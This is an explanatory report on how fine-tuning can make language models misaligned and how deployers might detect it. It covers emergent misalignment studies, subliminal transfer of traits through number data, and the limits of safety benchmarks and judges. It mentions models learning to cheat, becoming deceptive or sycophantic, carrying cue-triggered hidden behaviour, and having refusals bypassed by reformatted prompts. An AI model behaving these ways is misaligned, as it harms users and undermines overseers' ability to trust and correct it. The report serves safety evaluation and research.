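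*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that produced emergent misalignment by training models on unpopular tastes in art and music, or by reinforcement learning in which a model learned to cheat on harmless tasks. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions makes a model more likely to give evil answers. A firm could easily have wrong answers in its records, and one that uses reinforcement fine-tuning could unknowingly write a scoring rule that rewards cheating.

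Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built two datasets from a chemistry question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on either caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Some of the effect of the upvoted answers may be the ordinary drift that harmless data can cause, but the difference between the datasets shows that the quality of the answers matters even when nobody wrote them to do harm.

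Incidental features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a handful of good examples. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The misalignment effect is real but brittle, so a rate published for one dataset poorly predicts the rate for a slightly different one.

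### A malicious character

One explanation is that a language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning can change which kind it imitates. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that training on insecure code or wrong medical advice strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model had already learned.

Evans gives the reasoning behind this idea. A helpful assistant would rarely slip a security flaw into a beginner's program, but a malicious one often would. Suppose a model behaves as a mixture of the two, with weight w on the malicious character:

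P(insecure code) = w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.05

The two probabilities are invented for illustration. Increasing w by 0.1 makes insecure code 7.5 percentage points more likely, so training on insecure code increases w. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant would be as likely to supply it as a malicious one. Both probabilities are then 0.80, so changing w does not make insecure code more likely, and training does not change w. This accounts for the control experiment in which a good reason for requesting insecure code prevented the effect.

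Evans argues that the model turns malicious in general, and not just when it writes code, because every training example shows bad behaviour and nothing in the data pushes it to stay good elsewhere. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a later argument that general misalignment is also a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and reduces the training loss more efficiently.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues on a model without safety training supports the idea of a character. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code labelled as written by either "assistant" or "User_2". When the code was presented as the assistant's work, 58.2% of the assistant's later answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when the training conversations were between two numbered users. With secure code, the figure was below 3% under both labels.

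### A shared direction inside the model

If fine-tuning strengthens one persona, models trained on different bad data should show similar internal changes, and some do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then removed that direction at every layer. Misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. The directions found in models with different training data were also very similar, but all those models started from the same checkpoint, so the result is weak evidence about other base models.

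Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models with the same starting point can have different directions. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

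The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model increased it to 15.3%. Anyone who removed the insecure-code direction, assuming that it controlled misalignment in every model, would have made this one more misaligned.

### Similarity to the training data

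Li and colleagues propose a less dramatic explanation, that misalignment spreads to questions that the model represents in much the same way as its training prompts. They measured this before any fine-tuning. If a(q) is the original model's activations at the end of question q, and μ is the average of its activations at the end of each training prompt, then the distance between the question and the training data is

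d(q) = 1 − cos(a(q), μ)

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice or insecure code, in 12 combinations, and asked each one 822 questions from real users. Another model scored each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. They then sorted the questions by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and compared the groups' rankings by distance and by score. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer groups always had more evil answers. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from fine-tuning.

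The format of the training data also had a large effect. When the researchers presented the same content both as a request for advice and as a programming exercise, the programming version caused about half as much misalignment on average. This fits the theory, because the usual test questions look more like requests for advice.

Li and colleagues consider their results a rebuttal of the persona explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with original models told to act evil, and found that distance predicted evil answers in the fine-tuned models but, on average, not in the prompted ones. The results varied by model, however. For Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same with fine-tuning (about −0.65) as with the evil instruction (about −0.66). The comparison also shows only that fine-tuning differs from prompting. The persona explanation could still hold if fine-tuning strengthens a malicious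 character that appears more readily in some settings than in others.

The persona explanation better predicts which data are dangerous, because similarity alone doesn't explain why identical flaws do no harm when the user has asked for them. But similarity is more useful for predicting where the misbehaviour will appear, and the evidence against a single direction for all misalignment is strong. The two explanations probably describe different parts of the same process.

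### Could a deployer predict the effect before training?

A firm with an open-weight model could calculate these distances in advance, using only the original model, the training prompts and some test questions. Customers of a hosted service could not do this because they have no access to the model's activations.

The calculation ranks questions, but the firm cannot use it to predict whether its data will cause misalignment at all. The main results use activations from the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, so two datasets with the same questions would produce exactly the same distances even if one had good answers and the other had dangerous ones.

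The correlation of −0.73 also somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation for each combination, which a firm could not identify until after training, although many other layers also worked. Averaging the scores in groups smooths out much of the variation between individual questions. The distances were nearly useless for predicting the effect of rewording a question, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. The researchers did better with a direction fitted to the data, but fitting it required the fine-tuned model's answers.

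Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the models' later answers were, but they first had to fit their formula to answers from the fine-tuned models. They also tried several training schedules on one dataset, and none produced a meaningfully better-aligned model for the same amount of learning.

*Knowingly Wrong* describes a more direct way to flag suspicious datasets, which is to check the training data against "persona vectors", directions associated with traits such as evil. Unlike the distance between prompts, this check can take the answers into account. However, it requires someone to have thought of the trait and found a direction for it that works in the model in question. For now, a deployer who already suspects a dataset can work out where to look first, but cannot reliably confirm that a dataset is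 safe without training on it.

### Equal rates and different misbehaviour

Most studies reduce the outcome to one number, the share of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues built a test called EMERGE to find out what that number leaves out. It measures eight kinds of behaviour with 3,202 questions and excludes questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice gets no marks against it for giving more of the same. For each behaviour, the size of the change is

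Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 0% to 50% gives 0.5, and so does a rise from 60% to 80%, because each covers half of the remaining distance to 100%.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that others had used to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows the average change across all the datasets for five of the models.

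| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B have similar averages, but only Qwen became noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Gemma 4 31B looks fairly robust on average but became considerably more deceptive. The original models already gave deceptive answers in 46% to 70% of the relevant cases, so a change of 0.425 is smaller than it looks and would raise a rate of 60% to 77%.

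The eight questions from the original experiment did not detect much of this. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but a change of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one set of flawed maths data also produced a rate of 0.00, but a change of 0.31 in deception. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with 0.07 between repeated measurements of a single model.

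The single rate tracked the average change well, with a correlation of 0.84. But a lender needs to know about discrimination in particular, and a low overall rate does not rule that out. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar with two broader measures. Of 15 cases in which a model became misaligned or less truthful, only five involved both.

EMERGE showed no clear link between a model's size and its average change. This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.67, because its largest model had 70 billion weights and the earlier effect was most consistent above 200 billion. But EMERGE does show that other kinds of flawed data can affect small models too. The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table, since Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and Schreiber and Goldstein had seen results change with the seed. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage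 points on general ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be reduced ability. Qwen3.8 may have been unaffected because of its unusual design, in which LoRA could adjust the attention layers in only 16 of 64 places.

### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, a careful reader of the training data could in principle have found something wrong with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader would find nothing wrong, which they called subliminal learning.

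Researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Fine-tuning on code written by the teacher also passed on the preference.

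A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In Betley's experiment with evil numbers, by contrast, the associations were obvious. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter for sequence format removed between 23% and 38% of the number data.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights θ₀, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how small changes in the weights alter the model's outputs on some set of prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

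s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student at least partly towards the teacher's weights, and the student may also acquire the teacher's preference for owls. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because the same outputs could then correspond to quite different internal changes. It also covers only small steps and training on full output probabilities, whereas the student in the main experiment was trained only on finished numbers.

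Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps greatly but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models, mostly with 160 million weights, because these come in versions that differ in one respect at a time. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how much that preference had grown.

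| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Generating training data with an unrelated model therefore greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

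### Why reading the data may not help

The signal seems to lie in small statistical differences. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences in which each number appeared about as often as it did in the teacher's output. In the Pythia models, these sequences still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo they transferred 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more there. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer depended mostly on a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, and that it largely disappeared when researchers left those positions out of training.

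No single line of the data contains the trait in either case. An inspector could compare the numbers with those from an ordinary copy of the model and notice that some were too common, but would not know what the difference meant. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a trait and its statistical traces is nearly arbitrary and specific to each model. A teacher model that favours tigers and one that favours lions need not produce similar data, so nobody could compile a general list of warning signs.

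Automated methods may do better than human readers. The same work on transfer across modalities identified traits from LoRA's changes to the student's weights, without using the data. It also cites another team that recovered a teacher's trait from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain it. The signal can therefore be detected, but both methods require more than a conventional check for harmful content.

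A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences even when it trains on none of the teacher's text. In one common form of distillation (training one model to imitate another), the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed to the student this way too, with less training than the number sequences needed, even though they had screened the text for the animal and related words.

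Most of the traits in these experiments are as simple as a favourite animal, and nobody has shown how often harmful ones pass between models in commercial use. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that a trait usually weakened or held steady over repeated rounds of training. Still, the conditions for passing on a trait are easy to meet. A software firm without enough clinical letters might generate more with its fine-tuned Llama and use them to train a fresh copy of the same model. If the first model had become misaligned, the letters could pass that misalignment to the new copy even if a doctor checked every one and found no fault. To judge that risk, the firm would need to know which model wrote the letters and what that model had learned from, neither of which appears in the letters.

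## Can testing show what fine-tuning has changed?

A deployer who cannot tell from the training data what a model has learned can still send it prompts and read the answers. These tests need no access to weights or activations, so even customers of a hosted service can run them. Most of what researchers know about safety drift and emergent misalignment also comes from such tests, so any weakness in them affects that evidence too.

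### How a safety benchmark produces a score

SORRY-Bench, a typical safety benchmark, contains 440 harmful requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk. One asks for an anonymous death threat, another for help in removing a reserved parking sign. The tester sends each request to the model and passes the answer to a judge, also a language model, which outputs 1 if the answer helps with the request and 0 if it doesn't. A model that helps with 110 of the 440 requests scores 0.25.

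The benchmark's creators made this judge by fine-tuning a small Mistral model on 2,640 answers that people had labelled. Its agreement with human labels is 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most answers often get the same label, which makes chance agreement high. If two judges each label 95% of answers safe at random, they will agree on about 90% of all answers, but their kappa will be zero.

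Other tests use a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels content as safe or unsafe rather than checking whether the model complied. Judging content and judging compliance can give very different results. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a user asked for insults to use at a family dinner. One fine-tuned model only predicted an economic disaster, while another model supplied a list of crude insults. The SORRY-Bench judge gave both answers a 1, meaning that the model complied, but Google's tool for detecting toxic language rated the first answer 0.04 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

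Language models used as safety judges are least reliable on the subjects that matter most to a bank or a hospital. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six such judges and found them better at recognising violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most such advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI should not give it. Command-A reached the same safety verdict 98.7% of the time when the researchers translated an answer into other languages, but it labelled nearly everything safe, so its agreement with itself was only 0.09 after correcting for chance.

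### Scores that change with the random seed

Fraser and colleagues examined how much a SORRY-Bench score depends on details most people would consider trivial. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two collections of ordinary instructions, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including some control runs, they had 150 checkpoints.

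Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase was less certain. After four passes through the Dolly data, Llama 3.2 1B could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeating the test on a single checkpoint also changed the score, because models usually generate text partly at random. One fine-tuned Llama refused to write abuse about Asian students on one attempt and wrote it on another.

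A deployer can avoid part of this problem by running its tests several times on the exact checkpoint and settings its users will have. The training seed then matters only if the deployer retrains the model or relies on someone else's results for a model trained with the same recipe.

A customer who tests a hosted model thoroughly may appear to be breaking the provider's rules. When the researchers ran the benchmark on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated political campaign material. The benchmark's questions almost certainly triggered the warning, and the researchers dropped ten of them.

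### Incoherent answers and conflicting benchmarks

A fine-tuned model can also get a bad safety score because it has lost the ability to answer properly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and sent them 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. One dataset, ARC (unrelated to ARC-AGI), consists of multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with a single letter. After training on it, one version of Qwen3 4B also answered most of the harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those answers unsafe. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions responded "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe too.

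These labels overstate the danger, because a stray letter gives no help with hiding a body. But "safe" labels would not be reassuring either, because the test did not show whether the model would help if it could answer normally. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task. They cite research in which multiple-choice versions of harmful requests systematically got past models' refusals. They also recommend using another language model to measure how improbable the answers are, since incoherent text scores high on this measure.

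Safety tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same fine-tuned model, even when its answers are coherent. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of requests, although Llama Guard judged both. Changing the judge can also reverse the result. With more passes through the training data for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama Guard often classified fewer answers as harmful while the SORRY-Bench judge rated more as compliant.

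This may partly explain why the two teams disagree about longer training. Fraser's team used the SORRY-Bench judge and found that harmfulness stayed the same or rose with further passes through the data. Vishnubhotla's team mainly used Llama Guard and found that safety generally recovered in later passes. Their training settings also differed, so the judge may not be the whole explanation. A firm that uses one benchmark and one judge can be wrong even about whether safety improved or declined when the change is small.

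### A guard model checked against human readers

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then tested it on 291 harmful requests in each language. They used a guard model to flag answers and compared its judgments with people's. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% before fine-tuning to an average of 17.9% across three training runs, while they detected no change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when they trained without any Korean examples, so testing only the languages in the training data would have missed that increase.

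Native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs, without knowing which model had written them.

| Judge | Increase in unsafe Korean answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 14.1 |
| First outside reader | 6.0 |
| Second outside reader | 10.4 |
| Third outside reader | 9.6 |

All three readers confirmed that the model had become less safe, but the increase in unsafe answers they found was only about 40% to 75% of what the guard measured. One of the researchers, who also read the answers blind, found no increase. The guard seems to react partly to a fine-tuned model's style. After fine-tuning, it flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless requests, although nobody read those answers to check that they were harmless.

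The readers also disagreed with one another. On the same 150 prompts, one marked 26 of the original model's answers unsafe and another only 12. When the researchers repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, two of four readers detected an increase and two did not. This is good evidence that the guard can find real damage, but weak evidence of how much there is.

The problem probably extends beyond this guard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable on another's, and nobody has validated a judge on the answers of a newly fine-tuned model. Nikkumbh and colleagues advise firms to run the guard on harmless prompts as well, and to have a native speaker read a blinded sample before trusting a change in its score.

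### What 1,000 clean answers prove

Even a perfect judge cannot find a failure that does not occur during the test. Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and a firm tests it on n prompts drawn at random from real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Such limits are long established in statistics, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites papers on them from 1934 and 1983. Multiplying the limit by the number of conversations gives the number of failures still consistent with a clean test.

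| Test prompts, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 0.68% | 680 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero, but a firm with only 1,000 clean answers cannot distinguish a model that will never fail from one that will fail 200 times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the related point that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected failures in use.

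It is harder still to show that fine-tuning has changed the rate of a rare failure. If fine-tuning triples the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will most likely produce no failures either before or after. The chance of seeing none is 90% before fine-tuning and 74% after it.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time, because an ordinary comparison can leak information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 attempts typically contained no ordinary comparisons from either the original or the fine-tuned model. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that fine-tuning had made them rarer. The paper's faster method requires the models' token probabilities as well as their answers.

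A judge that misses failures raises the upper limit on the failure rate. If it catches only half of them, 1,000 answers without a flag give an upper limit of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. False alarms become a problem in large tests. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will raise about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 conversations, and if the true failure rate is 0.1%, somebody has to find about 100 real failures among them.

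### When real use differs from the test

The formula assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), an engineering paper, applies the same statistics to 604 cases, none of which failed. It gets a limit of about 0.5% and rightly confines the claim to the mixture of cases it tested.

Suppose that 2% of the conversations at a hospital involve abbreviated notes of a kind that the software firm left out of its test, and that the model makes a serious error in a fifth of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%, or 400 failures in 100,000 conversations. That exceeds the upper limit of 300 calculated from 1,000 answers with no serious errors. Adding more prompts of the old kind would only make the firm more confident in the wrong figure, because none of them would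 include the notes that cause these errors.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures: real prompts differ from test prompts, and there are often orders of magnitude more of them. More testing helps only with the second problem. Public safety benchmarks are especially far from ordinary use because they include requests, such as for death threats, that a hospital clerk would seldom make. A deployer can match real use more closely than the provider can, since it can draw test cases from its own records. But attackers choose prompts to cause failures, and some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a particular cue is present. A random sample of past use may include neither such prompts nor such cues.

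### Searching for side effects without a list

Benchmarks can measure only behaviour that somebody has thought of. The strongest case for testing comes from methods that compare two models' answers and look for any consistent difference. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated such a comparison:

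1. Collect a large set of prompts and sort them into groups with similar subjects.
2. Have the original and the modified model answer the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each group, show another language model about 20 answers from each version and ask it to describe how they differ. The description is a hypothesis.
4. Give the hypothesis to a third model, along with new answers that it sees one at a time without knowing which version wrote them. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the original model.
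5. Keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
6. Have a language model summarise the surviving hypotheses.

The fourth step tests the language model's opinion, because a vague or imaginary difference won't help anyone identify which model wrote an answer they haven't seen before.

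To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt a persona, such as a narcissist or a Buddhist. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and excluded prompts about the persona itself. In every run, at least one group of prompts led to a hypothesis that correctly described the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. This was a fairly easy test, because an explicit instruction probably changes a model more visibly than many fine-tuning side effects do.

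They then examined three Llama models, each modified in a different published way. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the first on the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model. The researchers changed ten facts in the second by editing its weights directly. Another group had fine-tuned the third to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses survived on average.

| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15) |
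|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A standard personality test, which measures only whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no", showed almost no change in the edited model. The comparison showed that the model now drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other subjects, a side effect nobody would have thought to test for. It also presented entertainers as dissidents, turned ordinary questions into questionnaires, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. One of the ten edits had named Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where a theatre director died, which probably explains part of the drift.

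Pope and colleagues put the cost at about $0.09 per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for the 200 hypotheses in each row of the table, not counting the cost of running the two models being compared. Almost any firm that can afford to fine-tune a model could afford this.

### What automated comparison misses

The Harry Potter model shows how much test results depend on the choice of prompts. Tests using statements about personality showed no difference from the original model. When given unfinished sentences, the fine-tuned model left blanks or got facts wrong more often than the original, even about people with no connection to Harry Potter. A firm that had used only the personality statements would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

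The method also looks for typical behaviour, so it can miss behaviour that appears in few answers. The researchers measured how well a scorer separates the two models by the chance that it gives a random answer from the right model a higher score than one from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. If the models differ in only 1% of answers, even a perfect scorer reaches just 0.505. The weakest differences that survived in these experiments scored about 0.57, which requires a distinctive behaviour in roughly one answer in seven. The 6% rate of misaligned answers that Betley's team found on its pre-registered questions would fall well below that.

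Other designs can find rarer behaviour. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real users to compare Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers before grouping those differences. This method detected harmful advice, although that difference appeared in only 3.4% of cases, and showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

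The same method failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was a woman. Some of the researchers had helped train that model in earlier work. The assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods are not yet ready to be used alone as safety audits, and suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption.

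The number of differences found is not a reliable measure of how much a model has changed, either. When Pope's team used a different language model to score the answers, the average number of surviving hypotheses for the edited model fell from 29 to 14 or 17, depending on the replacement. With all three scoring models, training on reasoning still ranked as the largest change and forgetting Harry Potter as the smallest. Deployers can best use the findings as leads for targeted tests.

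### Testing the clinical letters

A software firm that has fine-tuned Llama on clinical letters can find out by testing whether the new checkpoint writes better letters than the original. Testing can also show whether the model now helps with many more harmful requests, if people read some of the answers. An automated comparison of the two models on the hospital's own prompts may reveal common side effects that nobody predicted.

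The firm can also estimate an upper limit for the rate of serious errors. If doctors check letters for 3,000 randomly chosen past cases and find no serious errors, the rate for similar cases is probably below 0.1%. That would still allow up to 100 serious errors in 100,000 letters. Whether the hospital can accept that depends on what the errors would do to patients and on whether a doctor reads each letter before it goes out.

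No practical number of prompts can show that the model will never make a particular dangerous mistake, or that it has no hidden behaviour triggered by a cue the testers did not try. The firm also cannot learn from the answers alone why fine-tuning changed the model, so it has little basis for predicting what further training will do. If it retrains the model on next year's letters, the 3,000 clean results will apply only to the old checkpoint, and the doctors will have to check a new set of answers.

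## Can interpretability tools show what fine-tuning has changed?

A software firm that has fine-tuned Llama has both the original weights and its own, and can inspect both. Model diffing means comparing a model before and after training to find what has changed in its internals or its outputs.

Finding a difference between the original and fine-tuned models may be much easier than explaining either one. The activations for a single word combine many features, which nobody can fully separate. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so each position in its list of activations usually keeps much the same meaning. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's on the same sentence therefore cancels most of what they share, including most of what comes from the sentence itself. Similarly, a lawyer can compare two drafts of a long contract to find the altered clauses without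 understanding the whole contract.

The cancellation is imperfect. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, so a feature may look new when the model only stores it differently. They recommend treating apparent differences as hypotheses until someone has tested them.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

The simplest internal comparison comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They call it the Activation Difference Lens:

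1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of general text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the passages, separately for each position.
4. Turn the averages into words. One way is to insert an average into the model's activations during a simple prompt and see which tokens become likely. Another is steering, which means adding a multiple of the average to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests. This exaggerates whatever training added.
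5. Give the results to an AI agent, which guesses what the training was about and may put a few questions to both models.

One test used a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about cat coffee. The agent identified the preference without asking the model anything.

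The benchmark consisted of 33 models, each with one known quirk. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six were trained on harmful advice, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. Another language model graded the agent's guesses from 1 to 5. In most cases, a 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

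| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the traces are clear because of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss through a constant bias towards baking. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations thought to carry this bias and replaced it with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

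### Crosscoders

An average difference mixes everything that training changed. A crosscoder is meant to separate the changes. It is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on both models at once, with a single list of features, z, and a separate matrix for rebuilding each model's activations:

ĥ_base = W_base z

ĥ_ft = W_ft z

Each feature has one direction in the original model and one in the fine-tuned model. If the two have equal lengths, the models share the feature. If one has a length near zero, the feature belongs mainly to the other model.

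Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because only a limited number of features can be active at a time, and training favours those that most reduce reconstruction error. For example, a slight bias towards baking contributes little to the activations, so the crosscoder rarely learns a feature for it, even if it greatly affects what the model writes.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences between the models and added a second error to the training objective:

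‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the reserved features, so the shared ones cannot absorb the difference. The researchers also had both models answer the same kinds of prompt and included those answers in the training text, which made the differences larger. Training used about 200 million tokens.

They then steered the models with each of the three features whose lengths differed most. They counted a success if a feature changed the behaviour in question and the text that most strongly activated it fitted that behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten test models, while two earlier designs succeeded on six and four. Before steering, the original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. With the baking feature added, it agreed. This is stronger evidence than a suggestive list of words, because adding the feature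 produced the false belief.

In models trained on harmful advice, the crosscoder also revealed a feature that controlled refusals. Weakening it made the model comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. A firm that checked only for bad advice might have missed that training also affected refusals.

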